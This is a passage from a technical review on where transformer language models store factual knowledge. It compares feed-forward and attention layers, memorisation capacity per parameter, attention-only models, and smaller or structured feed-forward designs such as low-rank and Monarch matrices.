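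These studies also point to different layers. Dai and colleagues found their neurons mostly in BERT's top layers, while Meng's team found the strongest effects in the middle of GPT-2 XL. This may be partly because Dai's team examined the blank, where the answer has to appear, and Meng's team examined the subject.

### How much do attention layers store?

More recent tests mostly confirm that feed-forward layers matter more for facts than attention layers do, with one clear exception. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) knocked out spans of neighbouring layers and compared the damage to factual words with the damage to function words such as "the". Knocking out feed-forward layers gave the largest difference. Knocking out only attention layers gave a smaller difference, though still well above zero, and knocking out both gave no larger a difference than knocking out feed-forward layers alone.

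Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, is the exception. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but attention layers hold more of the factual associations in Qwen-type models. If that is right, the same replacement could make a GPT-type model lose more facts than a Qwen model.

Some of what attention appears to contribute to factual recall is retrieval rather than storage. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) for the view that attention layers fetch stored information and move it to where the model needs it. If so, disabling attention would damage recall even if the feed-forward layers stored every fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant,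 Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states its view of the whole process in its title.

Training a model with some of its parts frozen gets around this problem, because a part that stays at its random starting values cannot learn facts. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models to memorise 262,144 random pairs. Each answer was one of 512 numbers, so it took 9 bits to store. On a separate task, the models had to look up a pair that appeared in the prompt.

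| What stayed random | Trainable parameters | Pairs memorised | Bits per trainable parameter | Look-up in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Attention's queries and keys | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| The whole attention pattern | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

Models with frozen feed-forward layers could still look things up in the prompt but memorised little. Models with a fixed random attention pattern memorised two thirds of the pairs but mostly failed to look things up there. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers memorise and attention retrieves.

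The comparison is uneven, however, because freezing the feed-forward layers removed half of the trainable parameters, while freezing the queries and keys removed only 8%. The attention layers also kept learning through their value matrices in both versions with frozen attention. The figures per trainable parameter partly correct for this and still favour feed-forward layers by about two to one. Dong and colleagues also point out that the fully trained model stored more per parameter than any frozen version, so the two kinds of layer seem to store more when trained together.

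*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) makes a similar case for mathematics. Fine-tuning only the feed-forward layers taught models to apply theorems about as well as fine-tuning all layers. But the comparison did not include fine-tuning only the attention layers, which might have worked just as well.

### Counting the bits

Capacity experiments show most clearly that attention can store facts. To measure capacity, researchers need facts that a model cannot guess, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, simply invented people. Each person gets a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and templates turn these into a short biography. Leaving out the name, the number of possible combinations is

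2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

where 2 is the number of pronouns and 67,200 the number of birth dates. Choosing one combination takes log₂ of this number, or 47.6 bits. A model that recalls everything about a person has therefore stored 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li give a model partial credit for facts it only partly recalls. They add up the loss on the tokens that carry facts and ignore the rest of the sentence. If the loss on a person's attributes totals p nats, the model has stored about 47.6 − 1.44p bits about that person. They sum these bits over all people and divide by the number of parameters to get the capacity in bits per parameter.

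One study trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies, showing them each fact 1,000 times. Peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Width and depth hardly affected this. When the data needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. Ten million biographies contain about 516 million bits including names, so about 290 million parameters should be enough.

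These are favourable conditions. When each fact came up only 100 times, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk as well, the capacity for useful facts fell by another factor of 20. Marking the useful texts with a special token at the start reduced that factor to 2.

Allen-Zhu and Li then removed the feed-forward layers. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models made only of attention layers stored as many bits per parameter as models with feed-forward layers. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored less than two-thirds as much. So attention can hold facts just as densely, but it seems to need more repetition to learn them. Making the feed-forward layers much smaller without removing them had a negligible effect on capacity per parameter.

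This result is about capacity per parameter. Deleting the feed-forward layers without replacing them removes all their parameters, which is one reason the harm measured in deletion experiments depends so heavily on what the experiments hold equal.

The gated layer that most current models use also did worse when each fact appeared 100 times in training. Llama-style models stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2-style models, and replacing their gated layer with the classic one noticeably improved their capacity. Shazeer's test of gating had shown lower loss at equal size, so a design can improve average prediction and still be worse at learning moderately rare facts.

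Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can memorise by training them on random strings of tokens. A compressor that uses a model's predictions can store a string in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the string. If a random string takes 704 bits without the trained model and 300 with it, the model has memorised 404 bits. Adding up the memorised bits over all the strings gave about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. With ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity and then relied more on general patterns.

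Other measurements differ by more than a factor of four. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues on random labels and got only 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for a finished model, and got 2.0 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It calls this a lower bound, partly because training was short.

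| Source | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact 1,000 times | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact 100 times | About 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | Random pairs | 2.98 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | At least 2.0 |

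Estimates for real knowledge vary even more. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. The collections differ, but the gap is so wide that neither figure is much use as a forecast. The studies do agree that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

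### What halving a layer implies

Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 70B has 705 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it can hold 1.41 billion bits (176 MB), enough for the attributes of about 30 million invented people. Halving the layer would lower the limit to about 15 million. For the full layer, the limit would be 12 million people at 0.78 bits per weight and 53 million at 3.6 bits. These estimates assume that the layer stores facts at the average rate for a whole model, which the experiments did not test.

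Halving all 80 feed-forward layers would remove 28.2 billion of the model's 70.6 billion weights. At 2 bits per weight, capacity would fall by 40%, from 141 to 85 billion bits.

Whether the smaller model would store less knowledge depends on how much the original stored. If the original stored 1 bit per parameter, or 71 billion bits, a smaller model trained from scratch would still have room for all of it. If the original stored 1.8 bits per parameter, or 127 billion bits, the smaller model would lack room for a third of it.

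Large models are probably close to the limit of what they can memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 TB of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 GB, about a two-thousandth of that text. Most of the text is repetitive or not worth memorising, but such a model still has little spare room. If it shrinks, the facts it loses are likely to be the ones that came up least often.

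### Facts need parameters more than arithmetic

A model's weights must take up at least as many bits as the random facts it can reproduce. If they took up fewer, two different sets of facts would have to produce identical weights, and the model could not reproduce both. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a precise version of this bound, which implies that a model with 8-bit weights can never store more than 8 bits per parameter. In their experiments, rounding 16-bit weights to 8 bits after training had a negligible effect on capacity, and rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

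The bound does not set a minimum amount of arithmetic. Any one answer depends on a tiny part of what the model has stored, so in principle a program could find and read only that part. An ordinary feed-forward layer, however, uses all its weights whatever the text is about.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the separation of storage from computation with a mixture of experts. With 32 experts per layer, the model used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its storage capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. If that ratio held at a larger scale, a model with 70 billion parameters would use about 6 billion per token and store about 108 billion bits. An ordinary model with 6 billion parameters would do about as much arithmetic but store 12 billion bits. The experiments used synthetic facts and much smaller models, so the exact ratio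 may not carry over.

Other abilities may depend more on the amount of computation. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies that place factual recall in the lower and middle layers, and arithmetic and multi-step reasoning in the upper ones. It treats this division as a hypothesis to test. If the hypothesis is correct, a design that saves computation by leaving most weights unread could keep a model's facts but make it worse at reasoning.

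Shrinking a feed-forward layer reduces its stored parameters and arithmetic, but also its capacity to hold facts. Mixtures of experts, large learned memories and n-gram tables instead keep many parameters and read only a few per token. This saves arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but all the weights still have to be stored, so these designs help most when the unread weights can sit in cheaper memory.

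## What is lost when the feed-forward layers are removed?

If a model's capacity for facts depends mostly on its total number of parameters, a designer could delete the feed-forward layers and use the saved weights for more attention layers. Ndubuaku and colleagues at Cactus Compute, which builds AI models for phones and other small devices, tried this in a controlled study in July 2026. Their attention-only model came very close to a standard transformer of the same size, but it needed about twice the arithmetic and was worse at predicting text when the context contained few clues.

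### One attention-only model against three standard ones

The attention-only model had 20 layers and 24 million parameters. Ndubuaku and colleagues compared it with three standard transformers, each of which matched it in depth, training FLOPs or parameter count. All four models trained on 105 billion tokens of SYNTH, a corpus of machine-written questions, reasoning traces and answers.

| What the models have in common | Attention-only parameters | Standard parameters | Lead of the standard model (nats) |
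|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 24 million | 87 million | 0.470 |
| Training FLOPs | 24 million | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 24 million | 24 million | 0.0055 |

A lead of 0.470 nats means the standard model gives the average correct token about 60% more probability. At 0.0055 nats, the difference is about half a percent.

Every row compares the same attention-only model with a different standard model. The difference between the first and last rows shows that the 87-million-parameter standard model outperforms the 24-million-parameter one by about 0.464 nats. So nearly all of the penalty at equal depth is what any transformer would lose by shrinking to less than a third of its size, and very little of it is specific to removing the feed-forward layers.

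*Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that find a described object in an image. Removing the feed-forward layers from a four-layer decoder cuts its trainable parameters from 4.74 to 2.64 million, so a drop in accuracy could come simply from having fewer parameters. The experiment therefore includes an eight-layer attention-only decoder with 4.75 million parameters.

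A gap of 0.0055 nats is small enough that careless training could hide it or produce it. Ndubuaku and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, separately for each design, and the best rates differed by a factor of two. After 5 billion tokens, each design also did better with a different optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The advantage was about 0.02 nats, which is more than the final gap. By 30 billion tokens, the choice of optimizer made a difference of at most 0.002 nats.

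They also repeated the equal-parameter comparison with three pairs of runs. The standard model had the lower loss in two pairs, by 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In the third, the attention-only model did better because the standard model became unstable in the last 800 training steps. Until then, the standard model's loss had stayed within 0.002 nats of another standard run's, so the reversal is probably weak evidence about the designs, but the headline figure is based on only two pairs. Retraining a mathematically equivalent version of the same model changed the loss by 0.0015 nats, so the gap is 3.7 times the noise.

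The gap also shrank with training. It was about 0.02 nats after 31.5 billion tokens, at every model size they tried.

### What attention can compute alone

An attention layer's output for one token is

output = W_O · (a₁ · W_V · x₁ + a₂ · W_V · x₂ + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors of the tokens it can see, W_V makes the values, W_O is the output matrix, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on form the attention pattern. If the pattern is fixed, the layer only multiplies vectors by constant matrices and adds the results. Doubling every input then doubles the output, and a stack of such layers would multiply out into one linear map. The nonlinear steps in an attention-only model are the softmax that sets the pattern and the rescaling of vectors around each layer. A feed-forward neuron can switch off because of what one token's vector contains. An attention layer has to get a similar effect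 by changing which tokens it looks at.

That is still enough to answer questions from memory. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that one attention layer can store a set of random facts, with a parameter count roughly proportional to the number of facts. Suppose the question is about the capital of France:

1. One head attends to "France". Its matrices turn that token into the sum of the vectors for every answer stored with France, such as Paris and the name of the president.
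2. Another head attends to "capital" and produces the sum of the vectors for all capitals.
3. The layer adds the two sums. Paris is the only answer in both, so it gets the highest score.

The sums have to fit into the residual stream without blurring together, so in this construction the model width must be at least roughly the number of relations or the number of possible answers to one relation, whichever is larger. With a feed-forward layer, attention only has to deliver "France" plus "capital", and the feed-forward layer maps that combination to Paris. The model width can then stay small if the feed-forward layer's hidden width grows. Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer models of many shapes. The number of facts they stored grew in proportion to total parameters, and feed-forward and attention weights were largely interchangeable, as long as the model had enough attention to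 pick the subject and relation out of the text.

Ndubuaku and colleagues saw a similar shift while training their larger models. They tracked the stable rank of each weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the matrix has a strong effect. The query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. The last feed-forward matrix in standard models and W_O in attention-only models, which both write content into the residual stream, gained rank for much longer. This suggests that W_O takes over accumulating content, although a rising rank doesn't show what the content is.

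There was an older reason to expect attention-only models to fail. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that the token vectors in a stack of pure attention layers quickly become identical, an effect known as rank collapse. Each layer replaces a token's vector with an average over tokens, so the vectors move closer together. Once they are similar, their attention patterns are similar too, and the next layer mixes them even faster. If r measures how much the vectors differ, then

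r after a layer ≤ c · (r before the layer)³

where c depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, three layers take r to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001.

This proof covers attention without residual connections, where each layer's output replaces the token's vector instead of being added to it. With residual connections, the original vector can skip every layer, and the collapse need not happen. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas found that feed-forward layers can, in theory, slow the collapse. But when they removed the residual connections from three trained models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), the token vectors converged rapidly even with the feed-forward layers in place. They caution that this is not a fair test of the feed-forward layers, which had never been trained on such inputs.

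Rank collapse is therefore a poor argument for keeping feed-forward layers in a normal transformer. In Ndubuaku and colleagues' attention-only model with residual connections, the vectors in even the most collapsed layer still spanned about 173 of 512 dimensions. Removing the residual connections raised the model's loss by 0.75 nats. The model also needed a step that rescales queries and keys to a standard length before comparing them. Without this step, training diverged at the chosen learning rate, which could be mistaken for an effect of removing the feed-forward layers.

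### Where the remaining gap sits

Attention-only models had their largest deficit in the questions, where little earlier text is available to attend to. Before training, Ndubuaku and colleagues had predicted that the deficit would be largest on answers that require memorised facts. This was one of their eight predictions, two of which failed outright. By 105 billion tokens, the deficit had disappeared from the reasoning traces and the answers and remained only in the questions.

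They concluded that feed-forward layers help most when a model has to predict text from its weights alone. Predicting the opening words of a question tests this only loosely, because it depends more on a general sense of what people ask about than on any particular fact. LAMBADA and SciQ test the idea in other ways. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in SciQ, it answers science questions with a supporting text provided.

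| Model | Training text | Parameters | LAMBADA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | SYNTH, 105 billion tokens | 24 million | 0.111 | 0.742 |
| Standard, equal parameters | SYNTH, 105 billion tokens | 24 million | 0.134 | 0.661 |
| Standard, equal FLOPs | SYNTH, 105 billion tokens | 43 million | 0.178 | 0.634 |
| Standard, equal depth | SYNTH, 105 billion tokens | 87 million | 0.111 | 0.630 |
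| Attention-only | Web pages, 31 billion tokens | 24 million | 0.203 | 0.705 |
| Standard, equal parameters | Web pages, 31 billion tokens | 24 million | 0.181 | 0.707 |

The SciQ result is the clearer of the two. When the supporting text contained the answer, the attention-only model beat the standard model of equal size in all three pairs of runs, and the lowest attention-only score (0.718) was above the highest standard score (0.673). The extra attention layers don't fully explain this, because the 87-million-parameter standard model also has 20 attention layers and scored lowest.

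The LAMBADA results are harder to interpret. Ndubuaku and colleagues treat LAMBADA as a test of recall for models trained on SYNTH, because its passages are so unlike SYNTH text. If so, the standard model's lead over the attention-only model, 0.134 to 0.111, fits their account. But the largest standard model, with 3.6 times the parameters, scored no better than the attention-only one, which is strange if the test measures stored knowledge. When the two small models were trained on web pages instead, the attention-only model scored higher. The researchers suggest that the passages now resembled the training text, so attention could find the clue in them. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the result.

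Ndubuaku and colleagues expected a larger gap between models with and without feed-forward layers on ordinary web text, because it contains many tokens that the preceding words barely determine. Before training a matched pair on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, they predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats, and they then measured 0.040. The advance prediction gives this result more weight, although the range was generous at the lower end, since the gap on SYNTH was already about 0.02 after a similar amount of training. Still, the gap was about twice as large as on SYNTH, which is less dense in knowledge, and the standard model also did better on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions without a supporting text (0.478 against 0.447).

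All this evidence about factual knowledge is indirect. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, every model scored between 0.23 and 0.25, no better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. Models this small have too little knowledge for their scores to show a difference between the designs.

### Twice the arithmetic, four times the cache

Two models of equal size do the same amount of arithmetic with their weights, but the attention-only model has more attention layers, each of which adds 2 × n × d multiply-adds per token for a context of n tokens.

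The published sizes fit a standard block with 4d² attention weights and 12d² feed-forward weights, where d is 512. Twenty attention-only layers then have as many weights as five standard blocks, and at 2,048 tokens of context the count per token is:

| | Attention-only, 20 layers | Standard, 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds with weights | 21.0 million | 21.0 million |
| Multiply-adds with the context | 41.9 million | 10.5 million |
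| Total | 62.9 million | 31.5 million |

This agrees with the factor of about two that Ndubuaku and colleagues report. A program that skips the scores for later tokens would lower it to about 1.6. With 32,768 tokens of context, the factor would be 3.7, counted as in the table.

Memory use also rises, because four times as many attention layers need a key-value cache four times as large. Ndubuaku and colleagues recommend attention-only models for devices where parameters are the limit. The larger cache suggests that this advice holds best for short texts, because the cache for a long text would fill a phone's spare memory.

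When compute is the limit, it is better to keep the feed-forward layers. A standard model that needs the same training FLOPs as the model without them can have 43 million parameters, and its loss is 0.263 nats lower.

### Earlier designs that kept part of the layer

Merging the two layers is an older idea. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) removed the feed-forward layers but gave each attention layer extra keys and values, called persistent vectors, which are learned weights that stay the same for every text. One softmax covers both the earlier tokens and the persistent vectors, so a head can divide its attention between them. With as many persistent vectors as the feed-forward layer had neurons, the parameter count is unchanged.

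On enwik8, which tests character-by-character prediction of Wikipedia text, a model with 39 million parameters reached 1.01 bits per character, against 1.02 for the team's earlier transformer of the same size. A 114-million-parameter version tied with a 209-million-parameter transformer at 0.98, and was 0.01 bits worse than that transformer on a second character-level test. The gain looked bigger on word-level text, where the new model had a perplexity of 20.6, against 24.0 for a slightly larger, older model. However, the new model also let each head learn how far back to look, which the older one did not, so this gain may have little to do with the persistent vectors.

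The design moves the feed-forward layer into attention more than it removes it, since each token still attends to thousands of fixed keys. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried leaving out the persistent vectors, which shrank the model from 114 to 38 million parameters with the number of layers unchanged. They reported that the resulting model "performs poorly" and read this as a sign of how important feed-forward layers are, but they didn't try a deeper attention-only model with all 114 million parameters. The 2026 study also makes deletion look very harmful by comparing models with the same number of layers but fewer parameters.

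Pires, Vilarinho Lopes and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need*. Their translation models had a six-layer encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the translation. They measured quality on English-to-German translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

| Feed-forward layers | Parameters | BLEU | Tokens per second |
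|---|---|---|---|
| One in every block | 228 million | 35.6 | 111 |
| None in the decoder | 178 million | 35.2 | 133 |
| None in the encoder | 178 million | 34.7 | 112 |
| None anywhere | 127 million | 33.5 | 138 |
| One shared by all encoder blocks, none in the decoder | 136 million | 35.3 | 136 |
| The same, with the shared layer 12 times as wide | 228 million | 36.5 | 138 |

Removing every feed-forward layer lowered the score by 2.1 points, and adding a single shared layer to the encoder recovered 1.8 of them. Widening the shared layer until the model was as large as the original gave the best score. All six encoder blocks use this wide layer, so the encoder does 12 times as much feed-forward arithmetic per source token as the original encoder. The model is still faster because the encoder processes the whole source sentence at once, and the decoder, which runs once for each word it generates,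 has no feed-forward layers.

Language models like GPT and Llama have only a decoder, so they can't use this trick. Pires and colleagues also trained a decoder-only translation model. One wide shared layer raised its BLEU from 35.8 to 36.1 at equal size, but speed fell from 80 to 69 tokens per second. Translation may also make designs with few feed-forward weights look better than they would on other tasks, since most of what the output needs is in the source sentence.

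Cactus Compute has built a product on the same property. Ndubuaku's *Needle* describes an attention-only model with 26 million parameters that turns requests like "What's the weather in San Francisco?" into calls to the right function. The prompt lists the functions, so the model has to match and copy more than remember. Ndubuaku argues that this extends to any task where the facts are in the input. Needle beat several models with 270 to 600 million parameters on single function calls, though Ndubuaku grants that those models can do more and are better at conversation.

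Its successor, Cactus Compute's *Needle 2*, has 45 million parameters and no longer uses only attention. It has a per-token layer that takes little compute and mixes the numbers in each vector with a fixed matrix. It also has tables of learned vectors, which it looks up by recent tokens. The company has brought back both a step that works on single tokens and a separate store of weights. Needle 2 is a product with many changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much each of them helped.

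### What would have to hold in a larger model

The models in the controlled study have at most 87 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 70B. The result would carry over only if the gap stayed small in models that are both larger and trained for longer. Ndubuaku and colleagues compared model sizes only in training runs of up to 31.5 billion tokens, and trained for longer only at 24 million parameters.

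Losing rare facts is the bigger worry. Their account predicts a wider gap for larger models on knowledge-heavy text, where there is more to store. Allen-Zhu and Li's attention-only models also stored less per parameter than standard ones when facts appeared less often in training. In the controlled study, showing the models the same documents up to 18 times did not systematically change the gap, which stayed between 0.010 and 0.022 nats. But this gap is in average loss, which can change little even if a model loses many rare facts.

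Width might also become a limit. Llama 3.1 70B has a width of 8,192, and a relation such as "who wrote this book" has far more possible answers than that. The one-layer construction of Nichani and colleagues would not have room for them all. A deep model may be able to spread the work over many layers, but Nichani and colleagues didn't prove that it can.

If the feed-forward weights in Llama 3.1 70B were replaced with the same number of weights in attention layers of the existing shape, the model would have about 453 layers instead of 80. Its key-value cache at full context would grow from 43 GB to 243 GB. The deepest attention-only model in the controlled study had 48 layers. It trained without trouble, but at equal parameters it had a higher loss than the 20-layer model (2.175 against 2.134). The best depth may be different for a larger model, which could also use wider attention layers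 instead of more of them. Finding out what knowledge is lost would require training a matched pair of models, with and without feed-forward layers, that are large enough to score well above chance on questions that supply no supporting text.

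## Can a smaller or structured layer do the same work?

A less drastic option than deleting the feed-forward layer is to build it from fewer weights, or to arrange the same number of weights differently. The model is trained with the new design from the start, and every token still passes through every weight. So far, models with smaller layers have mostly performed like ordinary models of the same reduced size, or slightly better. They train faster, though by less than the drop in FLOPs suggests. It is unclear how many facts they lose, because researchers have mostly tested other things.

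### Low-rank and Monarch matrices

A square matrix with d = 1,024 has 1,048,576 weights. A low-rank version replaces it with a product U · V, where V maps the 1,024 inputs to, say, 128 numbers and U maps those back to 1,024. Each factor has 131,072 weights, so together they have a quarter as many as the original. The output can depend on only 128 combinations of the inputs.

A block-diagonal matrix cuts the 1,024 numbers into eight groups of 128 and multiplies each group by its own 128 × 128 matrix. By itself it never mixes the groups. A Monarch matrix, which Dao and colleagues proposed in 2022, therefore uses two of them with a shuffle in between:

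1. Eight small matrices transform the eight groups separately.
2. The program deals the results into eight new groups, like cards, so that each new group gets 16 numbers from every old one.
3. Eight more small matrices transform the new groups, and the program puts the results back in order.

The two sets of small matrices hold 262,144 weights, as many as the low-rank version. Each output now depends on all 1,024 inputs, but only 16 numbers pass from any old group to any new group.

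| Structure (d = 1,024) | Weights | Multiply-adds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Low-rank, 128 numbers in the middle | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Monarch, 8 blocks | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Monarch, 32 blocks | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Kronecker product | 2,048 | 65,536 |

A Kronecker product works like the 32-block Monarch matrix, except that all 32 blocks in a set share one 32 × 32 matrix, so it uses each weight 32 times per token. In *Compute Better Spent*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2024) tested these structures on small image classifiers. At equal FLOPs, Monarch matrices did at least as well as dense ones, and Kronecker products did worse.

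Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024), in *Building on Efficient Foundations*, brought the idea to language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced W₁ and W₂ with a structured pair each and left the function σ between them. With d = 1,024 and a hidden width of 4,096, the dense layer has 8.4 million weights. A low-rank version with 256 numbers in the middle has 2.6 million, and so does a Monarch-type version with four blocks. For the largest model, all versions trained on the same 25.5 billion tokens of web text, and all kept a dense layer in the first block:

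| Feed-forward layers | Parameters | Training FLOPs | Training time | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,274 million | 100% | 352 hours | 2.523 |
| Low-rank, 63% of the weights | 985 million | 79% | 302 hours | 2.554 |
| Monarch-type, 63% | 985 million | 79% | 331 hours | 2.563 |
| Low-rank, 32% | 744 million | 61% | 260 hours | 2.606 |
| Monarch-type, 32% | 744 million | 61% | 285 hours | 2.625 |

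The penalty ranges from 0.03 to 0.10 nats and shrinks as models grow. For the smallest low-rank layers, it was 0.118 nats in a 110-million-parameter model and 0.084 nats in the largest model.

These comparisons hold the amount of text equal. When Wei and colleagues held training FLOPs equal instead, models that needed less compute per token could train on more text. A 464-million-parameter model with low-rank layers and slimmer attention matched a dense model of 729 million parameters (perplexity 14.27 against 14.29). It also generated text 17% faster than a version of the dense model with shared key-value heads. This is useful when training is limited by compute rather than by text.

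With plenty of compute, the structured model's advantage mostly disappears. After training on 300 billion tokens each, the structured model with 464 million parameters had a perplexity of 11.61, and dense models with 353 and 729 million parameters had 12.34 and 10.76. Interpolating between the dense models gives about 11.7 at 464 million parameters, so the structured model was about as good as a dense model of its size, or very slightly better.

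### Why fewer FLOPs may not save time

In the 110-million-parameter model, Monarch-type layers with 63% of the weights reduced training FLOPs by 15%, but training took 4.2 hours instead of 4.0. At 335 million parameters, they reduced FLOPs by 19%, but training took 2% longer. Low-rank layers of the same size saved time in both models.

A structured layer can save less time than its FLOP count suggests, partly because the shuffle moves numbers around in memory, which takes time but counts as zero FLOPs. A GPU also spreads a matrix product over thousands of arithmetic units, and a small product leaves many of them idle. A structured layer replaces one big product with two smaller ones, and the second can't start until the first finishes. On an NVIDIA A100, Qiu and colleagues found that running time hardly changed with the number of FLOPs in models that needed fewer than about ten million.

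Processing 30,000 tokens at once keeps the GPU busy. Wei and colleagues found that low-rank layers with 32% of the weights ran 2.5 times as fast as dense ones at that batch size, compared with about 3.1 times expected from the FLOP count alone. The Monarch-type layers ran 2.0 times as fast as dense ones.

Generating text for a few users is the hard case, because each step processes only a few tokens. Wei and colleagues multiply U and V together in advance, which is possible because the layer applies no function between them. The program keeps both the factors and their product, and uses the product when the batch is small. This avoids a slowdown but gives up the saving, because the chip reads as many weights as in the original model and the file is larger.

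### Training problems and later attempts

Structured layers are harder to train than dense ones. The effect of a change in U on the product U · V depends on how large V is, and vice versa. If both are small, learning is slow, and if both are large, the loss can jump. Wei and colleagues start with a dense matrix alongside U · V and phase it out over the first half of training. In the largest model, this cut the penalty of the smallest low-rank layers from 0.084 to 0.031 nats, with the same training FLOPs as the dense model. Training the low-rank layers on more text instead, with the same FLOPs, worked slightly better (0.024).

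Qiu and colleagues found that a second cause of poor results is reusing the dense layer's learning rate, which makes a structured layer look worse than it is. The best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to a matrix's number of inputs, and each block in an eight-block Monarch matrix has 128 inputs instead of 1,024. Their rule sets the block's learning rate at four times the dense one, because the smaller size raises it eightfold and having two factors halves it.

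Even with this correction, their gain on text was slight. They replaced every matrix in small GPT-2 models with a generalised Monarch structure and got a lower loss than dense models at equal FLOPs. But the structured and dense models were about equal once they left out the matrix that scores the vocabulary, so the gain came mainly from that matrix and not from the feed-forward layers. Larger models spend a much smaller share of their arithmetic on that matrix.

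Later work has scaled low-rank training to models with up to 7 billion parameters. *LOST* (2025) adds a sparse part to each low-rank matrix to restore some of what the low-rank part leaves out, and reports results that match or beat full-size training. In *CR-Net* (2025), Kong, Liang and colleagues say earlier low-rank methods produce worse models and save little activation memory. In their design, each layer reuses the previous layer's output and computes only a low-rank correction to it. They report better results than other low-rank methods, a weaker claim than matching a dense model.

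*Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 39 training runs to find the best model size for a given compute budget. At the same budget, the best low-rank model is smaller than the best dense one and needs more training text, which fits Wei and colleagues' result at equal FLOPs. The paper estimates that low-rank models save up to 50% of inference compute at a training budget of 10²⁶ FLOPs, but it extrapolates this figure from much smaller runs.

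*Monarch-Muon* (2026) combines Monarch matrices with Muon, an optimizer that updates each matrix as a whole instead of weight by weight. Its two-block mixture-of-experts model matched the loss of a dense model while using fewer parameters. The dense model was trained with AdamW, an older optimizer, so part of the improvement may come from Muon. Using two blocks saves no weights in a square matrix, because the two factors together have as many weights as the original, and only 37.5% in a matrix four times as long as it is wide.

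### Hourglass layers

A standard feed-forward layer has a hidden width larger than d. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, instead stacked several layers with hidden widths smaller than d in each block. Each narrow layer shrinks the token's vector to its hidden width, applies the SwiGLU function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the stream. With K narrow layers of hidden width h, each block has 3 × K × h × d feed-forward weights. For d = 768, eight narrow layers with h = 384 have as many weights as one gated layer with a hidden width of 3,072.

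The shape alone made almost no difference. In models of 113 million parameters with identical attention layers, the best of four hourglass versions had a loss of 3.457, against 3.464 for the standard model, and another version was slightly worse than standard. The gain came when Liao and colleagues shrank the feed-forward layers and spent the weights on a wider model, which mostly enlarged attention. They held total parameters equal at each size:

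| Total parameters | Attention weights, standard | Attention weights, hourglass | Loss, standard | Loss, hourglass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 28 million | 51 million | 3.464 | 3.426 |
| 403 million | 101 million | 150 million | 3.087 | 3.064 |
| 906 million | 227 million | 415 million | 2.943 | 2.934 |
| 1,074 million | 269 million | 649 million | 2.810 | 2.810 |

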